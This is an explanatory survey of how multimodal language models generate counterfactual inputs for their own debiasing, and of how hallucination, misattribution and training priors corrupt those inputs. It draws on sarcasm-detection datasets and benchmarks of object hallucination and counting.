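# Errors in the counterfactual inputs that multimodal language models generate for their own debiasing

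## How a model's own counterfactual inputs are used to remove bias

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text. Such models often learn spurious correlations, which are links between a cue and a label that hold in the training data even though the cue doesn't make the label true. Debiasing tries to make a model rely less on these links, either during training or at prediction time. One method uses counterfactual inputs, which are altered copies of an input that show how the prediction depends on what changed. People used to make these copies by hand or with simple rules, but multimodal models now make many of them. These models sometimes misread an image or identify the wrong cue as the cause, so the debiasing can rely on false data.

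For example, *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) uses MMSD2.0, a dataset of roughly 24,600 Twitter posts, each with a text, an image and a label of "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic" that the model has to predict. The word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs appear unusually often in the sarcastic posts, though neither makes a post sarcastic. A model trained on these posts can gain accuracy by guessing "sarcastic" whenever either appears, but it will then mislabel a sincere post about the weather.

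This problem is worse because MMSD2.0 had already been cleaned. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MMSD2.0*, built the dataset because models could score well on the older version, MMSD, by using shortcuts. On MMSD, the text-only model RoBERTa beat the best system that also used the images by 6.6 percentage points, even though the sarcasm often lies in the clash between text and image (one post declares love for the city's traffic over a photo of a jam). Qin and colleagues blamed hashtags and emoji, among other things. Sarcastic posts had more than one hashtag on average, while the others had fewer than one, and about 81% of the emoji words appeared under only one of the two labels. They deleted all the hashtags and emoji and had crowd workers recheck every post labelled "not sarcastic", since in MMSD that label only meant that the post lacked a tag like #sarcasm. RoBERTa's F1 score, which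 combines precision and recall, then fell by about 16 points. The cues from "weather" and the mugs remained because no cleaning rule targeted them.

A standard way to measure such a link is the lift score:

lift = P(label | cue) / P(label)

Lift is the share of posts with the cue that have the label, divided by the share of all posts that have the label. In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 480 are sarcastic. The word "weather" appears in 50 posts, and 36 of those are sarcastic. Then P(sarcastic | weather) is 36/50 = 0.72, P(sarcastic) is 0.48, and the lift is 0.72/0.48 = 1.5. If the word were unrelated to the label, about 24 of the 50 posts would be sarcastic and the lift would be about 1.

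Wu and colleagues chart lift scores for words and for objects in images, and they treat any score above 1.0 as a positive spurious correlation. That reading is a bit hasty, because lift only measures how often a cue and a label occur together, and a word that really does signal sarcasm would also have a high lift. Lift is also noisy for rare cues. If a word appears in four of the invented posts and all four happen to be sarcastic, its lift is about 2.1, and that would happen by chance around 5% of the time. Lift can help find cues worth checking, but it can't show which of them are spurious or whether a particular model uses them.

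Lift scores are also hard to compare between datasets, because a cue's maximum lift depends on how common the label is. The training labels in MMSD2.0 are nearly balanced (9,572 sarcastic, 10,240 not), so no cue can have a lift much above 2 for "sarcastic". Wu and colleagues' table gives the older MMSD counts instead, probably by a copying mistake, since the scores they report for earlier systems match the cleaned version. They also test their method on classifying sentiment as positive, neutral or negative in MVSA-Multi, a set of 19,600 Twitter posts with three independent annotations each. Only 1,023 of their 13,438 training posts are negative, so a cue's lift for "negative" could in principle reach 13.

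### Two kinds of counterfactual input

Debiasing methods of this sort divide an input into core content, the part that should decide the answer, and context, which is everything else.

A context-only counterfactual masks the core content and keeps the context. The traffic post might become "I ___ the ___ in this city", with the jam blurred out of the photo. Nobody could tell from this whether the post is sarcastic. If a model still gives "sarcastic" a probability of 80%, when only about half of all posts are sarcastic, something in the remaining text or image is raising its estimate.

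An edited counterfactual changes one object, attribute or relation and should leave the rest unchanged. *Debiasing Multimodal Sarcasm Detection with Contrastive Learning* (Jia, Xie and Jing, 2023) uses ChatGPT to rewrite sarcastic posts with the sentiment reversed. For example, "What a fantastic hamburger!", above a photo of an unpleasant hamburger, becomes "What a terrible hamburger!" The text now agrees with the photo, so the correct label changes to "not sarcastic". Every other word is the same, so a model that relied on those words will tend to still answer "sarcastic".

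The same method works on images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn an octagonal stop sign into a diamond-shaped one and ask a model for its shape. A model that answers "octagon" is probably relying on a training prior, an expectation learned from training data that can override what an image shows. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) change a caption and its image together. For example, a child holding a remote becomes a child holding a toy, and ideally nothing else in the scene changes.

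Unlike an edited counterfactual, which has a known correct answer if the edit worked, a context-only counterfactual has no correct answer. When Wu and colleagues train on context-only inputs, they therefore deliberately give them the wrong label (a "reversed label") to discourage the model from treating context as evidence.

### Subtracting what the context alone predicts

The reasoning behind context-only counterfactuals comes from causal inference. The model makes one prediction from the full input and another from the context alone. The second prediction can't rest on the core content, which has been removed, so the method treats it as an estimate of the bias and subtracts it from the full prediction.

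*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) did this for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Models had learned to answer from the wording of the question, for instance "yes" to anything that starts with "Do you see". Niu and colleagues subtracted the effect of the question alone from the total effect of question and picture. *Towards Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Debiasing via Bias Purification* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to individual words in sentiment analysis of video clips. Yang and colleagues estimated a trained model's bias towards the more common label from what it would predict with no input, and its bias towards context words such as "very" and "also" from what it would predict if it saw only those words. They then subtracted a share of both predictions from its original prediction.

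Wu and colleagues remove bias from text and images together. Their simplest correction takes the model's predicted probabilities on the original input (p0) and subtracts a share of its probabilities on the text context alone (pt) and on the image context alone (pi).

Let x be the core content of an input and M its context, with x\* and M\* as their neutral baselines, and let Y(x, M) be the resulting prediction. The total effect of the input is Y(x, M) − Y(x\*, M\*). Part of this is the natural direct effect, Y(x, M\*) − Y(x\*, M\*), which is the effect of the core content when the context stays neutral. The rest comes through the context. Wu and colleagues want the direct effect, but measuring it requires Y(x, M\*), the prediction when the core content is present and the context is neutral. They have Y(x\*, M) instead, the prediction when the context is present and the core content is removed.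 Subtracting this from Y(x, M) gives the direct effect only if the effects of the core content and the context are additive. Wu and colleagues admit that these effects probably aren't additive inside a large model, and they list this linearity assumption among their method's limitations.

The subtraction also assumes that the context-only input contains all of the context and nothing else. If the mask leaves some core content visible, the method subtracts real evidence. The bias remains if the mask also covers the spurious cue.

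### The process in five steps

Most of these methods follow some version of the same five steps. Wu and colleagues' method illustrates the steps for context-only counterfactuals. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them for edited counterfactuals, with a method that trains a small model on pairs of images that share a question but have different answers.

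1. **Describe the input.** Wu and colleagues prompt a multimodal model such as Qwen2-VL-7B for a neutral description of the image, on the argument that a question about sarcasm would skew where the model looks. Sun and colleagues give their planner, Qwen3.8-27B, an image, a multiple-choice question and the right answer, and the planner has to state what is in the picture and where.

2. **Separate core content from context.** For text, Wu and colleagues have a language model pick out the words that carry the meaning, and whatever is left counts as context. They don't ask for the spurious words directly, because irrelevant words have no stable mark for a model to go by. For images, they use the model's attention while it writes its description, and the regions with the most attention count as core content. Sun and colleagues' planner looks for a wrong answer option that a single local edit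 could make true.

3. **Build the counterfactual.** Wu and colleagues put a neutral placeholder in place of each core word and a smoothed mask over the core regions of the image. In Sun and colleagues' method an image editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, carries out the planner's written instruction, which has to list what must stay the same.

4. **Score or train with it.** At prediction time the model runs on the original and on the counterfactuals, and the subtraction follows. In training, context-only inputs go in with reversed labels. Sun and colleagues train Qwen3.5-4B on both images of each pair, and on how a teacher model's answer shifts between them.

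5. **Filter.** Wu and colleagues compare pt and pi with p0 to decide which counterfactuals to use, and a router, a small classifier, decides which debiasing (if any) each input receives. Sun and colleagues have a multimodal model check that the answer flipped and that the rest of the scene stayed put. For edited video, *Taming Hallucinations* (2025) describes a majority vote among several multimodal models.

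Each step uses the previous step's output. If the planner reports a dog that isn't in the picture, the image editor gets an instruction to turn the dog brown and may well draw one. Only the filter, which is usually another model, can catch this error afterwards.

### Why models took over from rules and annotations

Having a model generate the counterfactuals has problems, but so do the alternatives. According to *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), standard remedies for spurious correlations assume that somebody has already annotated the misleading cue, and some struggle when the groups that break the pattern are very small or unknown. In the mug example, nobody had annotated the cue. Writing counterfactuals by hand is expensive, and Le and colleagues point out that an image-text pair needs someone who can edit both. Searching for existing pairs doesn't help either, since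 two photographs that fit the same caption can differ in many other ways.

Making counterfactual inputs by rule takes little effort, but the results are imprecise. Yang and colleagues picked out the content words with NLTK, an ordinary language-processing toolkit. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) describes a training method that blanks out the image, and lists this as a possible limitation because a blank image may miss subtler conflicts between text and picture in a cluttered scene. In work on gender bias in text, the usual rule swaps gendered words one for one. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses large language models to write fuller versions of the swapped sentences, which are more varied and closer to natural language, and then filters out the poor ones. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that, for images and text, rules and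 existing annotations are too coarse to tell core content from context within a single post.

A rule that blanks out an image makes crude mistakes that are much the same every time, so a person can find most of them by reading the rule. The mistakes a model makes when it generates counterfactual inputs are harder to find because they change from one input to the next. A model can also add an object that isn't there, which the rule can't do.

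### Hallucination, misattribution and what "its own" means

Wu and colleagues warn that multimodal models "may hallucinate or misattribute spurious correlations", and that using the models' counterfactuals indiscriminately can add noise to the training data. They don't count how often either happens.

A hallucination is a report of something that the input does not contain. For example, when Wang and colleagues show models a picture of a three-legged peacock and ask how many legs are visible, the models often answer "2" because peacocks usually have two legs.

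A misattribution names the wrong part of an input as the cause of a prediction, or as the spurious cue, and it can follow a perfectly accurate description. Suppose a post reads "Perfect weather for a wedding" over a sunny photo, and a classifier wrongly calls it sarcastic because of the word "weather". The model that generates the counterfactuals then names the wedding dress as the misleading cue. The dress really is in the photo, but it had nothing to do with the prediction, and correcting for it fixes nothing. (One of Wu and colleagues' own case studies comes close to this: the masking step treats quoted words such as "extra" as core content, while the explanation blames those same words for the false reading.)

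Anyone can spot the peacock error by looking at the picture, but detecting the wedding dress error requires removing the suspected cue and checking whether the prediction changes.

A model's "own" counterfactuals come, strictly, from the model being debiased or, more loosely, from a second model of the same kind. The image step in Wu and colleagues' work fits the strict sense, since Qwen2-VL-7B supplies the attention that picks the regions to mask and is also one of the two models they debias. Their text step uses a language model that they don't name. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) goes further by using one model to both read and generate images, and the model's reading of its own images helps decide what goes into its next round of training data. Sun and colleagues use a second model, with Qwen3.8-27B planning the edits for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

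If a model is biased toward describing every peacock as having two legs, the bias can distort both its answer and the description it generates for the counterfactual. The correction may then fail to remove that bias. A second model might detect the error, but two models from the same family probably share much of their training data, so this check can't be relied on.

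## How often models misdescribe images, and which cues cause it

To make a counterfactual input, a model first describes the original, and the later steps build on that description. Multimodal models describe most everyday photos correctly, and the mistakes they do make follow patterns. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* attributes mistakes to two biases. A model may rely too much on text, meaning the prompt and the words it has already written. It may also have a co-occurrence bias, a spurious correlation between objects that often appear together. Training priors cause another kind of mistake, as with the three-legged peacock.

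### Measuring the effect of a cue

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic way to find the objects that mislead a model. Llama-3.2, for instance, recognises a fire hydrant 96% of the time in a street scene, but only 83% of the time in an odd place such as a warehouse. When there is no hydrant, the model reports one about seven times as often in a street scene as in a random picture.

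They use two rates, both from yes/no questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?":

perception accuracy = P("yes" | the object is in the image)

hallucination rate = P("yes" | the object is not in the image)

The gap in each rate is its value for images with the cue minus its value for images without it. In the hydrant example, the gap in perception accuracy is 96 − 83 = 13 points.

To find the cues, the researchers have GPT-4 list 32 things that commonly appear in pictures of the object. They use further GPT-4 prompts to remove anything that is part of the object (a laptop's screen) or hard to detect (sunlight). OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object by name, then scores every image for each remaining cue. The researchers sort the images by score and question the model about the 50 or 100 highest-scoring images and the same number of lowest-scoring ones, using three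 wordings of the question. They calculate the gap for every cue and keep the one with the largest. For LLaVA and birds, that cue was a feeder.

The table shows how often models answered "yes" on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with labeled objects. The figures are percentages, averaged across object types.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
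|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, hallucinates less than the older models here but does worse than all of them on 100 classes from ImageNet, another photo collection. There it reports absent objects in 18.8% of high-cue images and 1.9% of low-cue ones, a factor of about ten. Hosseini and colleagues write that the cue multiplies hallucinations on ImageNet by at least 18, but that fits only the four older models. Such ratios don't mean much when the lower rate is close to zero.

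The gaps in perception accuracy come partly from picking the cue with the largest gap, since picking the largest of many random gaps would also produce one. To measure this, the researchers sorted the images at random in sets of 16 sortings and kept the largest gap from each set. On COCO, the random gap was 8.7 points for Qwen2-VL and 10.6 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 15.2 and 20.4 for the best real cue. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong cues, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points and the random gap was 5.3, so there is little sign of an effect. Detector errors are less of a concern, since people agreed with the detector on about 93% of the COCO images they checked.

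Spurious ImageNet provides a cleaner test of hallucination because it is an existing set of photos that contain a cue but not the object, so nobody has to pick the largest gap. Qwen2-VL reported the missing object in 9.5% of these photos and 1.1% of random ones, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 3.2% and 0.3%. The effect is real, but selection may have inflated it somewhat in the SpurLens results, where the high-cue rates on the same classes were 12.1% for Qwen2-VL and 5.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

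### What models report when the object is gone

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the object from an image and asked the model whether the object was there. A multimodal model cuts an image into small square patches and turns each patch into a token, the unit it processes. Before the tokens reached the vision encoder (the part of the model that processes images), the researchers used existing outlines of the objects to delete every token whose patch touched the object.

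As a check, they asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with a photo of a howler monkey in a tree. When they covered the monkey with a black mask, the model mentioned the silhouette of an animal floating in the air. When they deleted the monkey's tokens instead, it described branches and leaves and reported nothing wrong. This is only one photo, but it suggests that deleting tokens leaves less evidence of the removed object than a black mask does.

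Qwen2-VL still reported the deleted object in 35.3% of the high-cue COCO images and 15.1% of the low-cue ones. Llama-3.2's rates were almost identical, and LLaVA's were 40.0% and 16.4%. On HardImageNet, Qwen2-VL reported the deleted object in half of the high-cue images. A general tendency to answer "yes" explains little of this, because on completely black images Qwen2-VL answered "yes" about 5.5% of the time for COCO objects and LLaVA never did.

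These rates are far above the 13.5% and 1.8% for COCO photos that never contained the object. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the strangeness of images with missing patches. Another likely reason is that the object was originally in these scenes, so what remains fits it unusually well. For example, a person who saw a rider sitting in mid-air above a field would also think of a horse.

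A context-only counterfactual is much like an image with the object removed. Wu and colleagues smooth over the core regions instead of deleting tokens, but the removal method may not matter much for some models. On high-cue HardImageNet images, Qwen2-VL reported the object 53.1% of the time under a black mask and 50.2% of the time after deletion. Llama-3.2 did clearly worse with the mask (44.0%, against 31.5% after deletion), perhaps because a black shape still shows the object's outline.

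If a method subtracts the context-only prediction, these mistaken "yes" answers are useful because they are the bias the subtraction is meant to estimate. But the estimate may be too high. Qwen2-VL invents an object in 13.5% of natural photos with a strong cue and in 35.3% of photos with a hole where the object was. The two sets of photos differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing the object causes additional false reports. Subtracting those as well would overcorrect. When a method asks a model to describe the masked image, or to confirm that the core content is gone, every mistaken "yes" is an error.

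### Better prompts and the vision encoder

Hosseini and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt on three models, and none of them closed the gaps. Taking a majority vote over three wordings helped slightly. A prompt that told the model to attend to key details and beware of misleading backgrounds raised the hallucination rate on high-cue images from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Giving Llama-3.2 a list of possible misleading cues cut its hallucinations by more than half, but its perception accuracy on high-cue images fell from 95.1% to 73.3%. Even naming the single strongest cue, which the researchers knew only from analyzing the same images, barely changed Llama-3.2's hallucination rate (11.0% to 10.3%).

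The remaining change was to ask for a general description first and for the object afterwards. This matters here because Wu and colleagues also start with a neutral description. It did reduce invented objects, from 9.5% to 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 5.6% for LLaVA. But Qwen2-VL's accuracy on objects without their usual cue fell from 91.9% to 82.3%, and LLaVA's from 85.2% to 72.0%, while both lost only two or three points on objects with the cue. So for these two models, a neutral description trades invented objects for missed ones, and the missed ones are mostly in unusual places. (Llama-3.2's accuracy hardly moved.)

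Hosseini and colleagues argue that prompts can't fully solve the problem because the vision encoder is itself biased. They averaged the encoder's output over each image's patches, trained a simple classifier on these averages for each HardImageNet class, and found a gap roughly as large as the full model's.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An average over all patches always includes the background, and a classifier trained on photos of monkeys in trees can learn to link monkeys with trees whatever the encoder does. Classes with large gaps in the encoder test also didn't reliably have large gaps in the full model (the correlation was 0.25). The encoder probably contributes something, but it's hard to tell how much.

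### Swapping an object for an unlikely one

SpurLens compares separate photos, which can differ in many ways besides the cue. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes one object in a photo and compares a model's answers before and after.

The researchers started with 757 COCO photos. For each object they wanted to replace, they sampled a second object that often appears with it. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, then chose a replacement from a list of objects that rarely appear with the second object, and wrote a description of the altered scene. A segmentation model outlined the old object, and the researchers enlarged the outline so that the old shape wouldn't constrain the new object. An inpainting model, which fills in part of an image, then painted the replacement. After the researchers discarded poor results by hand, 1,387 counterfactual images remained.

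Suppose the original shows a person on skis and the counterfactual shows a bear on them. Xu and colleagues calculate three numbers:

- The contextual object accuracy change is the drop in accuracy on the companion, here the skis, once the person has gone.
- The absent object accuracy change is the rise in accuracy on objects that are in neither picture but often appear with people, such as a backpack.
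- The counterfactual object hallucination rate is the share of counterfactual images in which the model denies that the new object, the bear, is there.

The name of the last one is confusing, because a model that overlooks a bear hasn't invented anything. "Miss rate" is clearer.

Across nine models, accuracy on the companion fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points, and accuracy on absent objects rose by 0.2 to 10.2 points. The miss rate for the new object ranged from 6.8% for LLaVA-NeXT to 29.3% for InternVL2.5-8B, with Qwen2.5-VL at 27.3%.

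A high miss rate for out-of-place objects needs to be compared with the miss rate for ordinary ones, because a model may often miss both. Qwen2.5-VL also missed 30.0% of the companions in the unaltered photos, where everything was in its usual place. It answers "no" a lot, which is also why it almost never reports absent objects. Six of the nine models missed the new objects less often than ordinary companions, perhaps because the new objects tend to be larger or more central. InternVL2.5-8B is the clearest exception, missing 29.3% of the new objects and 11.1% of the companions. The miss rate doesn't really support Xu and colleagues' suggestion that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more prone to spurious correlations than older ones.

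The errors may also come from the inpainting. A badly painted bear is hard to recognise whether or not bears belong on skis, and the enlarged outline may cut into the skis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. Besides filtering the images manually, they checked the edited regions with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The score for the old object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and the score for the new one rose from 20.6 to 27.5, so the new object is recognisable on average. Some trace of the old object may remain, because its score after the edit (22.4) is slightly higher than the new object's score before it (20.6), although the surroundings could produce the same difference.

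Artefacts could easily explain some of the missed bears and missed skis, but they don't explain why models become more accurate about absent objects, since bad painting should cause more mistakes. False reports of an absent object fell from 24.8% to 14.6% for Kimi-VL, and from 27.6% to 20.5% for InternVL2.5-8B, when the object that usually appears with it was removed. This is good evidence that co-occurrence causes hallucinations, at least in those two models. In most of the others, the rate changed by less than two percentage points.

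### Invented objects in captions

Yes/no questions are easy to score, but the process in the previous section needs open descriptions. The usual measure for those is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the image. It has two versions:

CHAIR-I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

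If a model writes ten one-sentence captions that mention 40 objects in total, and two of the captions each contain one invented object, then CHAIR-I is 2/40 = 5% and CHAIR-S is 2/10 = 20%. CHAIR-S is more useful for debiasing because one invented object can spoil a counterfactual.

Xu and colleagues asked seven models for brief descriptions of their images. An invented object appeared in 44.1% of Qwen2.5-VL's captions overall and in 54.7% of its captions for counterfactual images. The other six models also did 7 to 10 points worse on the counterfactual images than on all images. These gaps understate the difference between counterfactual and original images, because about 65% of all the images are counterfactual. If each image got one caption, Qwen2.5-VL's rate on the original photos must have been about 25%.

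Some of that difference may come from the editing, though. CHAIR counts any object that isn't on the list as a hallucination, even if the caption correctly mentions an extra object that the inpainting model added or visible remains of the old one. The true effect of an unusual scene on captions is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but even the 25% for unedited photos is high for a process that builds on the description.

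### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

In the tests so far, the misleading cue is another object in the scene, but a model's familiarity with an object can also lead it to misdescribe that object. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on images of a puma with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes, and similarly altered flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has, because questions in earlier tests had often contained the wrong answer.

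Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged only 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. Without the optical illusions, whose yes/no questions can be guessed correctly half the time, the average was about 11%. Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg. Of all answers about the altered images, 75.70% would have been correct for the usual version, so most of the mistakes weren't miscounts.

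Yes/no questions didn't help. The models usually said yes when asked whether the five-legged puma was an animal with four legs. Their accuracy on such questions fell from 100% on the original images to 25.11% on the altered ones, which is worse than guessing.

The models can count legs. According to *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0% on the altered animals but close to 100% on animal-counting questions without the conflict. Training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals raised the score on altered animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%, with much smaller and less consistent gains on the other altered objects. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of models' vision encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. So for leg counting, the encoder's output contains the information, but the rest of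 the model doesn't use it. This doesn't contradict the SpurLens result about encoders, because recognising an object in a strange place is a different task from counting the legs of one in plain view.

The background makes these errors more common. When Vo and colleagues removed it, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that followed the prior fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of that drop became correct answers, and the rest became other mistakes. For flags and boards, removing the background also meant redrawing or changing much of what makes them recognisable, so the effect isn't due to the background alone.

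This experiment is close to the measurement that Wu and colleagues need but don't have, because the core content is present and the context is neutral. Even with the context actually removed, the models are wrong more than 60% of the time. A training prior tied to the core content itself would remain even if the context were removed perfectly.

People also found some of these images hard, with accuracy ranging from about 45% to 96% under time pressure. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a test that is easy for people, with 554 pairs of images that differ in one small count, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. By majority vote, people got 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones right. On multiple-choice questions with four options, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In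 77% of their mistakes on altered images, the models gave the usual count.

Models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when an edit removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, compared with 22% to 36% when an edit added something. This is a problem for counterfactuals that remove things, and it is consistent with the SpurLens finding that models still report objects whose patches have been removed.

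Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Calling a parrot "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the trigger seems to be the picture rather than the word. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images were digitally altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. In two models they examined more closely, the image regions with the counted parts received 35.2% and 19.6% more attention when the answer was correct. Boosting attention to those regions added another 3.3 points on average, using the best of 12 settings for each model, chosen on the same images. Even with the warning, the models' average accuracy was only 53.8%.

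### Newer models, and a case where the image wins

Newer models do better on these tests, but not by as much as their progress elsewhere might suggest. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok-4 were about as biased as the models before them. The most recent results come from CounterCount, which tested mid-2026 models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), both open-weight, did best on altered images, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored below both. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, except in Gemma-3, where they did worse.

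These scores may understate what the newest models can do. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for their main results. They tested four models with reasoning, but not the two closed ones. Tools that crop or enlarge an image could also help. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on altered images from five areas, including clothing and brain scans. Without tools, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on originals to 46.7% on altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. Crops and enlarged views improved both models' answers, but had little effect on several open models or made their answers worse. The prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, which probably made the drops larger than they would be with neutral wording.

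Models don't always follow their priors, however. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence like "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, both models favoured "moon". With it, they favoured the usual word in only about a quarter of roughly 430 cases. The researchers traced the conflict between picture and prior to a few attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input affect each word. By strengthening or weakening these heads, they could shift the answer toward either one.

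The setup somewhat favours the picture, because the word that stands for the picture is whichever suitable one the model already rates highest when it has the image. But the scenes also differ, since the sun is a whole object that a model can recognise by itself, while a fifth leg is a small change to an otherwise normal-looking animal. Models seem to follow their priors over the image mainly when the unusual detail is small and the thing around it is very familiar.

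### Why unusual images matter for debiasing

Many edited counterfactuals contain that kind of detail. Qwen3.8-27B, the planner in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, probably describes the original images well, since most of them are presumably ordinary and it also receives the right answer. But after the edit, a model has to check that it worked. On CounterCount's altered images, even Qwen3.8-27B is wrong more than a third of the time. A checker that makes this mistake will usually report that nothing has changed, so the pipeline may discard good counterfactuals, especially those that conflict most with models' priors.

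Some original images are unusual too, and debiasing is meant for these images. A model that relies on streets to recognise hydrants needs to learn from hydrants in warehouses, but its own descriptions are most likely to leave those hydrants out. If the description doesn't mention the hydrant, the next step has no basis for treating it as core content, so the hydrant stays in the "context-only" counterfactual that was supposed to exclude it.

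## Errors in separating core words from context

Splitting a post's text seems easier than reading an image because the model is given every word and only has to decide which ones should determine the label. The typical error is therefore to mistake context words for core words, or the reverse, rather than to hallucinate.

### The prompt and the placeholders

Wu and colleagues give a model the post and its image and ask for two lists, one of "main content words" and one of "context words". Main content words are those that carry meaning, such as emotional, thematic or descriptive words. Context words are generic, stylistic or non-essential, such as stop words ("the", "of") and filler adjectives. The model must explain its choices before giving the lists.

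The method uses only the list of core words, replacing them with placeholders and treating the rest of the text as context. Core words may well be easier for a model to recognise than irrelevant ones, but the context then depends entirely on that list. If the model overlooks a core word, that word stays in the context, and if it mistakes a misleading word for a core word, the context loses that word.

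The wording of the prompt makes both errors likely. Wu and colleagues say they want the content relevant to the prediction task, but they never mention sarcasm or sentiment in their prompt. Their own example of a spurious word, "weather", is thematic, so a model that follows the prompt would probably list it as main content. The placeholder would then hide it, and the later subtraction couldn't remove its influence. The model would probably make the opposite error with stylistic words such as "oh" and "sure", which mean little by themselves but are much of the reason that "oh sure, great plan" sounds sarcastic.

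Wu and colleagues don't name the model that does the splitting. It is probably multimodal, since its prompt includes an image, and it may be one of the two models they debias (Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B). Without training on the task, Qwen2-VL-7B labels 71.9% of the MMSD2.0 test posts correctly, compared with 60.2% for always answering "not sarcastic". A model that often misclassifies posts will probably also have trouble identifying which words make a post sarcastic.

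Earlier work on text supports this. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 separate "causal words" from "context words" and rewrite the causal ones to change the label. They then trained small models on the results. On sentiment, where GPT-3.5 was up to 93% accurate, its counterfactuals raised the small models' accuracy by about 11 points. On TACRED, where a model has to name the relation between two things in a sentence, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of only 22% and its counterfactuals made the small models about 4 points worse. GPT-3.5's weakness at the task may not be the only reason, because TACRED also has 42 labels and stricter rules for valid edits.

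### Two worked examples

Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with two posts from the training set. One has the text "nothing says equality like discrimination" above a news headline about two brothers who want Christians to be free to discriminate. The post is sarcastic, and the model's probability for "sarcastic" rose from 79% to 99% after debiasing.

Masking turns the text into "nothing says ___ like ___". Wu and colleagues write that the sarcasm comes partly from the clash between the two missing words and partly from the fixed template around them. By their account, the template is therefore core content, but masking leaves it in the context-only text. The method then treats the template as bias, although it is evidence of sarcasm. That evidence isn't conclusive, since "nothing says summer like ice cream" is sincere.

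Wu and colleagues take the rise to 99% as a sign that background cues had been supporting the non-sarcastic reading, but an uninformative context would give almost the same result. If the context-only predictions were 50/50, subtracting 40% of them from 79/21 would leave 59/1, which is about 98/2 after rescaling. Wu and colleagues report neither the context-only predictions for this post nor which of their corrections they applied.

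In the other post, a fan defends someone called Jongin, saying that people should ask whether their own favourites are even "enough" before they call Jongin "extra" and "too much". The post is labelled "not sarcastic", but the model assigned "sarcastic" a probability of 53%, which fell to 28% after debiasing.

Here the masking step replaced the words inside the quotation marks, so the method treated them as core content. Yet Wu and colleagues explain the improvement by saying these words were the spurious evidence, because they often appear in sarcastic posts online. If so, the words should have stayed in the context-only text, where the subtraction could have reduced their influence.

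The improvement may have come from the quotation marks rather than the words. The marks stayed in the masked text, and people often use them to show irony. The photo could also have caused the improvement. Removing only the quotation marks, then only the words, and checking the prediction each time would help identify the cause.

The "after" probabilities could also be the model's predictions for the masked posts, with no subtraction. This would fit the explanation of the Jongin post, but it would mean that the model was still 99% sure that the equality post was sarcastic with both "equality" and "discrimination" masked. The supposed context would then contain nearly all the evidence the model needed, and subtracting the prediction based on it would remove much of a correct answer.

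In the equality post, real evidence ends up in the context, and in the Jongin post either the mask or the explanation is wrong about the cause. Two posts are too few to show how common such errors are. Wu and colleagues don't measure the accuracy of the split, though they admit that mistakes in it can carry over into the debiasing. Both problems are still a bad sign, because they appear in examples meant to show the method working.

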